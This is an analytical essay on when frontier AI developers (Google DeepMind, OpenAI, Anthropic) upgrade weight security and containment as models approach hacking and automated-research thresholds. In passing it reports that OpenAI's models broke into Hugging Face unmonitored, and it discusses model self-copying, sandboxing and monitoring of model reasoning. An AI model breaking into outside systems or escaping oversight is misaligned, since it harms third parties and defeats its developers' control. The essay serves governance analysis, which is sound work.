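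Gemini 4 Argon is the most recent case. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reports that Google introduced it to a group of trusted cyber defenders on 30 September 2026, and that Google's own engineers were already using it for daily work. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that these defenders and Google's internal teams would get the model without its guardrails on hacking. Before a general release, Google wanted to strengthen four things: its defences against misuse, its defences against malicious instructions hidden in the model's inputs, its monitoring for misalignment, and the isolated environments in which the model runs. Preventing theft of the weights was not among them, though Google may have thought its security was already sufficient.

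*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on 13 October, almost two weeks after the model's limited release, sets out Google's approach to its safety and security. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses CCLs and TCLs separately. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reports that Google could not rule out that the model had crossed various thresholds. If these include a misuse CCL, treating the model as though it had crossed that CCL would mean either applying Security Level 2+ or deciding that the existing security was adequate.

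We can't tell from the publication date when Google finished its tests. But version 3.1 allows Google to skip the full assessment before a low-risk release to a small number of trusted testers, provided it would accept the remaining risk even if the model had reached a threshold. A small group of users may well pose little risk of misuse, but limiting the release doesn't reduce the risk from theft in the same way, because stolen weights are just as dangerous when the model has few users.

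### Who decides what an alert means

A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the TCLs and the higher security standard in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The review's main criticism was that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability. The framework doesn't specify when outside experts must be involved or what information they would receive. It also doesn't explain the difference between "significant" and "severe" CBRN harm, so an outsider can't check whether Google has classified a model correctly.

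Google has some reason to avoid rigid rules. Anthropic set a numerical buffer that it later found it couldn't measure, and Google's staff know more about its models and defences than any outsider. But alerts matter when a strict answer would delay a valuable model, and judgement is most likely to go wrong in those cases.

The rule on adequate security leaves Google a lot of discretion in that judgement. Google may accept a lower level than it recommends if, for example, the protection matches what other models with similar capabilities have. This makes sense when equally capable weights are freely available, because stealing Google's then adds little risk. The comparison makes much less sense between two closed models, because a rival's poor security doesn't make Google's weights any safer. Google also argues that its recommended levels do little good unless the whole industry adopts them,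 which gives it another reason to wait for others.

Later versions of the framework addressed part of this criticism. Google matched security levels to CCLs in version 2.0, set out its criteria for accepting risk in version 3.0, and added a governance section and more detail on its assessments in version 3.1. The GovAI reviewer found the governance section thin because it leaves out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. Version 2.0 named three internal councils as examples of the bodies that would review and approve the response to an alert, whereas version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

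Version 3.1 doesn't require Google to tell anyone outside the company about an alert when it happens. Google aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". An alert comes earlier, when a government could still ask whether the next security upgrade had started.

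## OpenAI: precautionary classifications and the halt to insecure work on Astra

In September 2025 Google deleted its framework's sentence about putting development on hold. OpenAI kept a provision for a halt in its policy and applied part of it in August 2026. It stopped some work on an unreleased model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the policy's highest threshold for hacking.

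### Two levels with different deadlines

OpenAI published the first version of its policy in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025 and was still in force when the Astra case began. It covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

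Each field has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping people with basic training create a known biological threat. A model at Critical creates a danger with no precedent. In hacking, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

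| Level | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| High | During development | Before external release |
| Critical | During development; work halts until OpenAI has specified a standard | During development, whatever the release plans |

The Critical threshold has the stricter deadline because a model that crosses it could do severe harm before its release. OpenAI's examples include an individual using such a model to hack military or industrial systems, and an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

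The deadlines for securing weights are almost the same at High and Critical, since High already calls for controls while a model is in development. Critical calls for stronger controls, which OpenAI had not described, and for stopping work until it has. Read literally, this lets work resume once OpenAI describes the controls, even if nobody has implemented them, but another passage requires sufficient safeguards throughout the development of a Critical model.

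The High controls, listed in an appendix, are limited access, multi-factor login, several layers of defence, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. Access to the weights "may require additional approvals", so a second person's consent is optional. OpenAI doesn't say which attackers the controls are meant to stop, so it is hard to place them on RAND's scale or compare them with Anthropic's ASL-3.

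OpenAI does most of its testing late, running automated tests before deployment and testing a checkpoint during development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could cause severe harm before release. To make up for this, it promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. It also expected to update the framework with a standard for Critical models before any of its models reached that level.

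That update did not come in time. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. By then OpenAI already suspected that Astra was Critical. On 5 November OpenAI was still using the Critical rating, applying it to a specialised hacking model, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. It does not appear to have published a third version of the framework by mid-November.

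### Two models treated as High without proof

OpenAI had acted under uncertainty twice before, at the lower level. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users, and treated it as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The system correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. It did no better than earlier models on a set of virology troubleshooting questions.

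OpenAI chose the High classification because its previous models had already been close to that level. It reasoned that each recent improvement might look minor by itself, but several together could take a model over the threshold. This is a good argument against any rule that compares a model only with the one just before it. Anthropic dealt with the same problem by comparing each model with the last one it had fully assessed.

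The system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model, describes the safeguards against misuse at length. On theft, it mentions additional security controls to reduce the risk that somebody steals a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests. *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review, called the card's one paragraph on security "vacuous" and criticized OpenAI for not making clear whether it had implemented the High controls. The review added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to meet it.

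The second case involved hacking. OpenAI's models improved from 27% to 76% on one kind of hacking challenge between August and November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. The company expected this to continue and began planning as though every new model could reach High. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High because, according to the system card, OpenAI "cannot rule out the possibility" that the model was capable enough. Sam Altman, the chief executive, did not express this uncertainty when he called it the first model that "hits" High for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

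In its launch announcement, OpenAI listed safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced abilities, and enforcement against abusers, none of which would affect someone who had copied the weights.

The new rating formally required no additional weight security, because OpenAI applies the same High security controls in every field and already treated GPT-5.3-Codex and other recent models as High in biology. If it followed its policy, those models had High security before their hacking ability became a concern. Security adopted for one danger can therefore protect weights against another that the company hasn't yet recognised, as long as the second doesn't require stronger security.

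### From "cannot rule out" to Critical in 25 days

*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI took a week to discover that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then began tightening security across its research systems and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra.

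OpenAI was already slowing its research when the results for Astra came in. In the first week of August, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert judgement. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was introducing stricter security controls and pausing only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them.

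OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The strictest security requirements now applied to all work with Astra and to all other work related to hacking. Some of Astra's training and testing met them, but "a significant number of workloads" (jobs on the research computers, such as training runs or sets of tests) remained paused until staff had moved them to more secure environments. Safety and alignment work was to move first. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it tried smaller ones and looked for better evidence that its models would behave as intended.

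That large run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place for it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, described the run as training for future versions of Astra and said some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

In the same post, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a newer test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Working with experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into complete attacks. OpenAI released Astra two days later with safeguards that restricted its hacking abilities.

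If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, it would have halted insecure work on Astra 25 days later. Anthropic had left open whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold, but OpenAI settled that question for Astra within a month and judged that the precaution was justified.

### What protected the weights, and what contained the model

Some of the measures OpenAI announced were meant to stop people from stealing Astra, and others were meant to stop Astra from attacking someone else's systems. A few help with both.

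| Measure | Against theft of the weights | Against actions by the model |
|---|---|---|
| "Enhanced model weight protections and encryption" (7 August) | Yes | Only if the model tries to copy itself |
| Encrypted checkpoints and stronger access controls (described on 3 September) | Yes | Only if the model tries to copy itself |
| Cutting risky workloads off from the internet and internal networks | Yes, by closing routes out | Yes |
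| Fewer standing privileges, better security logs | Yes | Yes |
| Sandboxes, which are sealed environments for running code | Indirectly | Yes |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions | Little | Yes |
| Alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use | No | Yes |

The first two rows contain everything OpenAI has said specifically about the weights. The second row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which gives no starting date for either control and doesn't specify which attackers the controls should stop.

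Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key, so it helps against someone who breaks into the storage system or steals a disk. It helps less against an intruder on the machines that run the model, where the weights are decrypted, unless those machines use confidential computing. Its value also depends on who can obtain the keys and whether older checkpoints are encrypted too, and OpenAI has not explained either point.

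OpenAI gave much more detail about containment. For example, it estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The difference could be deliberate, because a company has good reasons not to tell thieves how it guards its weights. But OpenAI's September account of how a Critical model could cause harm described only two routes: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions. A thief fits under the first, but most of the safeguards OpenAI described for that route were aimed at users of its own service.

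### The weights before 7 August

Astra's weights already existed when OpenAI announced the new controls. Staff had spent several days testing the model, and some of its training must have been under way in July for OpenAI to have paused it.

| Date | What is known for Astra |
|---|---|
| *A*: capability exists | By the first days of August, possibly in July or earlier |
| *B*: OpenAI can't rule it out | The night of 6 August |
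| *C*: work on stronger security begins | July for the research systems; by 7 August for the weights |
| *D*: stronger security covers every copy | Not published; some workloads had still not moved on 18 August |

Unusually, OpenAI began the security upgrade before it knew that Astra might need it. It did so because of the July incident, so chance shortened the exposure window. Without that incident, OpenAI would probably have started the whole upgrade on 7 August.

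OpenAI has not described how it protected Astra's checkpoints until then. The checkpoints should have had at least High security, because Astra's predecessor was already at High in hacking and OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach that level. The High controls include data encryption, so it is odd that OpenAI presented checkpoint encryption as a new safeguard in September. Perhaps the older encryption didn't cover checkpoints in the research clusters, or the newer kind is stronger.

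OpenAI says that Astra has the dangerous capability. Unless the older controls were good enough for a Critical model, Astra's weights were inadequately protected for at least some days, and perhaps several weeks. There is no public evidence that anyone stole them.

### A halt that applies to one workload at a time

OpenAI required every Astra workload to meet the new security requirements and stopped any that didn't until they complied. It did this because it could not rule out a Critical capability. The framework does not state that trigger for the Critical level, but it does call for additional safeguards during development when OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach that level.

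Stopping work this way interrupts much less of it than stopping everything. In an invented example, 20 workloads use a model, none meets the new standard, and engineers can move one a day to a secure environment. If all 20 wait until the last has moved, the company loses 20 × 20 = 400 workload-days. If each resumes as soon as it has moved, the company loses 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210. If eight already met the standard and kept running, the loss falls to 78. A company will be more willing to order a halt on weak evidence if it loses less work, and researchers have a reason to help with the move because their experiments resume sooner.

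The halt does more to contain a model than to protect its weights. Pausing a workload immediately stops the model from attacking anything through it, but the checkpoint it used remains on disk. In the example, the last workload's copies stay in the old environment for 20 days, whether the company stops everything or only the insecure work. Pausing does remove some decrypted copies from the memory of running machines, and it delays the creation of more capable checkpoints. To protect existing checkpoints, the company has to encrypt, move or delete them on the day it pauses the work. OpenAI may have done this, since its system card mentions both secured checkpoints and paused workloads, but it hasn't said in which order.

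OpenAI also did less than the policy requires. Development of a Critical model should halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, but OpenAI let some of Astra's training continue throughout August and restarted the largest run four days before it announced the Critical rating. The most charitable reading is that the new requirements for workloads were the missing standard, and that work resumed only where they were met. OpenAI has never published them under that name, so outsiders can't check when the standard was ready or whether the largest run met it. Meeting the standard was especially important for that run because it would produce weights more capable than those that had caused the alarm.

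Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also still protect its model better than the competitor does. OpenAI did not invoke this clause for Astra. In February 2026, Anthropic was more open about the same competitive pressure when it withdrew its commitment to pause. Axios quotes its argument that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on.

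### Whether it came too late

OpenAI stopped insecure work within a day of its finding, which is about as fast as a company that waits for a result can react, but it can be criticized for waiting. It had almost 16 months, from April 2025 to August 2026, to write a Critical standard for hacking. In that time it saw scores on one kind of hacking test nearly triple in three months, predicted that the trend would continue, and treated a model as High because it couldn't prove otherwise. If it had begun preparing Critical security when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it would have had six months. Anthropic took about seven months to activate ASL-3 after publishing its plan for it.

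OpenAI's existing safeguards also had weaknesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* stressed the company's admission that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped in July. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. These gaps suggest that protection during development had fallen behind the models, though they offer little direct evidence of how OpenAI stored its weights.

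A standard written in 2025 might have protected against the wrong things, because much of what OpenAI built in August responded to weaknesses it discovered only in July. Earlier controls would also have slowed research for months based on a forecast, and OpenAI says that even the shorter effort caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". These are fair reasons for leaving the details of containment open, but weaker reasons for leaving the security of the weights open. RAND had published a detailed list of measures against theft in 2024, and OpenAI could have adopted one of its security levels without knowing anything about Astra.

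OpenAI's explanations of the pause don't quite agree. On 18 August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had underlined the urgency (Fortune, 2026). Two weeks later a spokesperson told Forlini that Astra was several weeks late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face" and OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe. Both can be true, since the two-week training pause followed the incident and the halt on Astra work followed the test results. But the second account makes it doubtful that the test results alone would have stopped as much work.

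Outside checks have done little to settle these questions. On 7 August OpenAI promised to let government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test Astra's capabilities. Such tests can show how dangerous the model is, but not whether anyone could steal it. The framework calls for independent security audits and public summaries of their main findings, but no summary covering Astra's weights appears to have been published.

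OpenAI has since begun to apply more of its safeguards before test results are in. It paused again in late September, for 11 days according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published after that pause, describes a process in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before external release. OpenAI also considers it responsible to train its frontier models without live internet access, which closes one route for stealing the weights and one for the model to escape. The first review still comes after the research stage, by which time checkpoints have existed for a while. Until then, their safety depends on the security OpenAI gives every research cluster by default.

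## Automated AI research: a threshold that may be recognised only afterwards

OpenAI's first safety review comes at the end of the research stage. That is late for a model that can do AI research, because its developer can use it to improve the next model as soon as a usable checkpoint exists, without releasing it. A thief who copies the checkpoint can do the same.

Stealing an automated researcher gives the thief a way to build better models, including models with abilities that the stolen one lacks, whereas stealing a model that can help with biological weapons gives the thief that ability and perhaps a little more after further training. Using an automated researcher this way would take a great many chips, which rules out most criminals but not a state with its own data centres. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success in AI safety would involve, predicts that the weights of such models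 will be among the most sought-after resources in the world.

The ability to speed up AI research is also unusually hard to recognise in time, because the clearest evidence of it is faster progress, which appears only after the model has been in use for a while. By contrast, experts can judge a plan for a biological weapon without anyone building the weapon.

### The security each developer tied to AI research

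All three developers have two thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's thresholds in the table come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company has since replaced.

| Developer | Threshold | Weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | AI R&D-4: a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 |
| Anthropic (2025) | AI R&D-5: a model can dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute | At least ASL-4, against theft by states |
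| Google DeepMind | Acceleration: use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Google's Security Level 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Automation: a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | SL4 |
| OpenAI | High: a model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | The High controls |
| OpenAI | Critical: a model fully automates AI research, or makes a new generation of models arrive in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Work halts until OpenAI has specified a standard |

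The lower thresholds require little new security at two of these companies. Anthropic has had ASL-3 security since May 2025, and OpenAI already had to apply its High controls because of its models' abilities in biology. The upper thresholds are much harder to prepare for. SL4 probably takes a year or more to build, and OpenAI has not published a Critical standard for any field.

Some of these thresholds can only be recognised in hindsight. A model meets the second half of OpenAI's Critical definition only after it has been speeding up research for months. Anthropic's definition of AI R&D-5 was better in this respect because a projection was enough. The company would count the threshold as crossed if it observed or projected two years' worth of growth in effective compute within a single year. Effective compute grew by an average of 35x a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years' worth was roughly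 1,000x.

### The marker at two to eight hours

Anthropic also set a marker below its two research thresholds, which was the ability to complete, without help, a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model couldn't do this, Anthropic considered both thresholds ruled out. By the time a model could, the company aimed to have met the ASL-3 Security Standard or be close to it. It would also publish a progress update and begin testing for the thresholds themselves.

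This is one of the best timed of the three developers' rules. Software tasks are quick to set and grade, and a model that can do a day's programming is still far from replacing a researcher. The security work was supposed to be nearly finished when the first warning came, so a slow or unclear test of the real threshold would have mattered less.

The rule had two weaknesses. Anthropic only "aimed" to have the security ready, and the marker covered only ASL-3. Anthropic had no similar marker for when ASL-4 security should be nearly ready, although that would take longer to build. We also can't tell whether the marker would have worked by itself. Claude Opus 4 passed one of its two tests in May 2025, but Anthropic activated ASL-3 that month because of concerns about biological weapons.

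A marker of this kind also stops being useful once models pass it. After models passed this one, Anthropic had to judge directly whether a model could replace a junior researcher.

### How ruling out became a matter of opinion

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already expressed this doubt about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

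Version 2.2 was still in force, and it required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. Anthropic did not formally treat Opus 4.6 that way. But when it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Such a report covers much of what AI R&D-4 would have required apart from security.

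The doubt did not affect how the weights were protected, because Anthropic's strongest models already had ASL-3 security. Reaching AI R&D-5 would have required a change in security. Anthropic's statement did not mention that threshold, and the software marker could no longer rule out that it had been reached.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. One reason it gave was a "zone of ambiguity", in which a model has clearly come close to a threshold but nobody can show whether it has crossed it. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

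Developers are likely to recognise the threshold for automated AI research later than other capability thresholds. A fair trial would have to follow research teams with and without the model for months, and during that time the developer would be using the model to build its successor.

### A threshold measured by the pace of progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. It replaced the two research thresholds with one, which a model would reach if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic explained in version 3.1 that it meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, which is harder because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

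The wording changed again in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. There are now two ways to meet the threshold:

- *Substitution.* Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- *Acceleration.* Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal pace. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

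The normal pace here is either the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. For example, suppose that in a normal year developers use 3x as much compute and their methods become 3x as efficient, for a total of 9x. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81x.

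Version 3.4 also clarified that the acceleration route doesn't apply if progress is steady or slowing, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be far slower without AI. This is because Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which each model speeds up the arrival of the next.

That makes sense for Anthropic's purpose, but it makes the threshold a poor guide to when the weights need protection. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved Anthropic's pace of research, but a new model doubles it again. The pace is unchanged, so the threshold isn't met. A thief with plenty of chips who stole the model would still have one that can double the pace of research. The risk from theft depends on how much the model would help the thief, which Anthropic's own rate of progress measures only indirectly.

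Observation also comes late, as an example with invented numbers shows. A company finishes a new model every four months, and each scores 4 points higher than the last on a capability index. Then it finishes model 0, which doubles the pace of the company's research.

| Month | Newest model | Score expected at the old pace | Actual score | What the company can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model 0 | 100 | 100 | Nothing unusual |
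| 4 | Model 1 | 104 | 108 | One good result, possibly luck |
| 8 | Model 2 | 108 | 116 | Progress has probably sped up |
| 12 | Model 3 | 112 | 124 | The pace has doubled for a year |

If the company waits until month 12 to be sure and then needs a year to reach SL4, model 0's weights lack that protection for two years. In that time the company makes as much progress as it would have made in four years at the old pace, and every model it builds is exposed as well. Acting on the first good result, in month 4, would shorten the window from 24 months to 16. To close it, the company would have to start a year before model 0 exists, relying only on a forecast. Anthropic allows for this by counting an acceleration that it "expects". But a forecast leads to better security only if crossing the threshold obliges the company to improve its security.

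### What the threshold now calls for

In version 3, Anthropic separates what it recommends to the whole industry from what it plans to do itself. It recommends that any developer whose models reach the automated-research threshold make a strong argument that stealing the weights would not make anyone, including groups backed by the most capable states, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security roughly in line with SL4. It adds that the developer should guard against insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

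Anthropic's own plan specifies no security level for this threshold. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but lists them under biological and chemical weapons. A model presumably gets the same security whichever danger is in question, so ASL-3 is in effect the minimum for automated research too. Anthropic also plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on security. It plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious insiders, both human and AI.

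A reader commenting on *The Checklist* had already argued that even SL4 would be too weak. The reader considered extreme security at the point where AI research substantially accelerates the most important thing to get right if powerful AI comes soon. A state would presumably make stealing the weights a top priority, and SL4 isn't meant to stop a state's top-priority operations. If the reader is right, Anthropic's recommendation is one level too low and its own plan may be two levels too low.

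### A plan with dates instead of a trigger

A company can avoid the problem of late triggers by improving security on a fixed schedule, whatever its tests find. Anthropic has partly done this. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which version 3 requires, sets public goals with target dates. The table draws on the current roadmap and on Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of goals it has completed or changed.

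| Security goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three moonshot projects | 1 April 2026 | Two started by 2 April |
| Work out what research under extreme security would need and cost | 15 May 2026, later moved to 30 September | Broadly achieved |
| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Keep central records of all critical development work and search them with AI | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
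| "Leveling up across the board": most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due; physical security of data centres added |

These dates don't depend on any capability test, so an ambiguous result can't delay the work. Anthropic also records publicly whether it met each goal. This is an advantage over version 2.2, under which Anthropic had no public schedule for ASL-4.

The goals protect the weights less than one might expect from how many there are. The prototype that checks outputs helps against tampering with a model, but not against copying it. In February Anthropic had listed other possible projects that address theft more directly. One would have studied whether confidential computing could protect models throughout their development, and another would have had all staff, including researchers, use models without access to the raw weights. Anthropic chose two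 other projects instead.

The project on extreme security is closer to what SL4 requires. Anthropic postponed its first phase in May to put more people on the general improvements, and said it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it had built small test environments, mainly to find out how much they would reduce productivity, and had done little on their physical security. Anthropic now plans to move some inference into isolated environments "in the near future" and has begun using some of the other controls. It has not announced a date for isolating training, which produces new checkpoints.

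The schedule is also late by Anthropic's own forecast. The company thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate research "as soon as early 2027", and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. But its largest security goal, the general improvements, is due in July 2027. Anthropic is therefore accepting a possible exposure window of six months if the threshold arrives in January. Even for July, it has promised only a "strong majority" of a list of improvements and has not promised SL4.

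Anthropic can also change the dates, because they are goals, not commitments. It says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't meet it. It had a sensible reason for the delay in May, since the general improvements probably protect today's weights more than a prototype would. Still, a missed date doesn't require Anthropic to stop anything, whereas under the old policy an unfinished upgrade could halt training.

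### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

In version 3.4, Anthropic repeats its main argument for withdrawing the promise to pause: if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. In February, Anthropic also said that the zone of ambiguity made it hard to persuade anyone else of the danger, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that a company might be unable to meet the highest security levels alone, as RAND had warned about SL5. Anthropic could have made ASL-4 easy to meet by defining it loosely, but it thought that would defeat the purpose.

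Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people supposed. An Anthropic employee, writing personally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Version 2.2 has such a warning in a footnote. If a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Otherwise, the requirement stood. Under version 3, Anthropic promises to delay work for the sake of safety in only two situations.

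The first condition is that Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model over the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is that it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, in which case Anthropic will match their level of protection. Neither condition is easy to meet while OpenAI and Google have models of similar strength and keep their security secret.

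Critics object less to the reasoning than to how few commitments it leaves. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complained that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. He concluded that it has almost no meaningful commitments left about when to release a model. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the change among Anthropic's actions that he found hard to reconcile with its stated concern for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by thezvi, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing costly choices it had made for safety or security, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological requests very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Those choices are evidence of good intentions, but none of them commits Anthropic to a level of weight security.

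The argument about competitors is also weaker for theft than for pausing. Pausing lets rivals get ahead, but failing to protect an automated researcher may let the least careful rival obtain it, so a company has a strong reason to secure its weights even if no other company does. Anthropic's argument still has force because security slows research, and SL4 would slow it a good deal. That justifies limiting how much speed the company gives up, but it doesn't explain why the company promises no level above ASL-3.

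### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The rising share doesn't measure how much faster research is going, since the tasks Claude leads may be the easier ones.

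According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". The report attributed the speed-up of 2025 mostly to causes other than AI, but said AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend since.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and was less sure. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from the Risk Report's figures. Over a year, the difference between 1.97x and 2x is about 11 days of normal progress, far too little to measure. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic,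 leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date in question. So even an outside reviewer with unusual access could not determine by then whether the weights Anthropic held in July belonged to a model over the threshold.

On 26 October Anthropic filed a prospectus for selling shares to the public, warning investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it amended the prospectus to say that this had already occurred.

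On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus again, having now determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says that this model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and does not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. The two statements are compatible because the system card assesses a single model, while the amended prospectus makes a forecast.

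Good timing requires declaring a threshold met based on a forecast. Anthropic acted before it had a model that it considered past the threshold, and so avoided the year of waiting in the example above. But it has not said which models it expects to speed up AI research, by how much or when, and it had forecasts about future models left out of METR's public assessment. It said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from other AI developers. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's website.

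The decision also has no clear effect on how the weights are secured. Under version 2.2, such a projection could have counted as AI R&D-5, which required at least ASL-4 security. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's recommendation to the industry now implies roughly SL4 for a company in its position, but its own plan is unchanged. The rules for "highly capable" models may not apply yet either, because they cover models over the threshold and Anthropic has not classified any current model as over it. The company says it is still evaluating the implications. Unless it brings the date forward, its main security goal is due nearly eight months after it declared the threshold met.

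## Laws that require protection before or during training

Anthropic wrote its own rule, so it could declare a threshold met without changing how it secured its weights. A legislature can remove that choice. It can also base the duty to protect weights on something the developer knows before training begins, which would set an earlier deadline than any of the three companies set for itself. Few laws do this, and the one with the earliest deadline never took effect.

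### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) gave developers several duties to fulfil "before beginning to initially train a covered model". The first was to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. These protections had to be appropriate to the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats", which the bill defined as adversaries with great expertise and resources that can attack through computers, physical entry and deception. This definition fits the state hacking groups at the top of RAND's scale.

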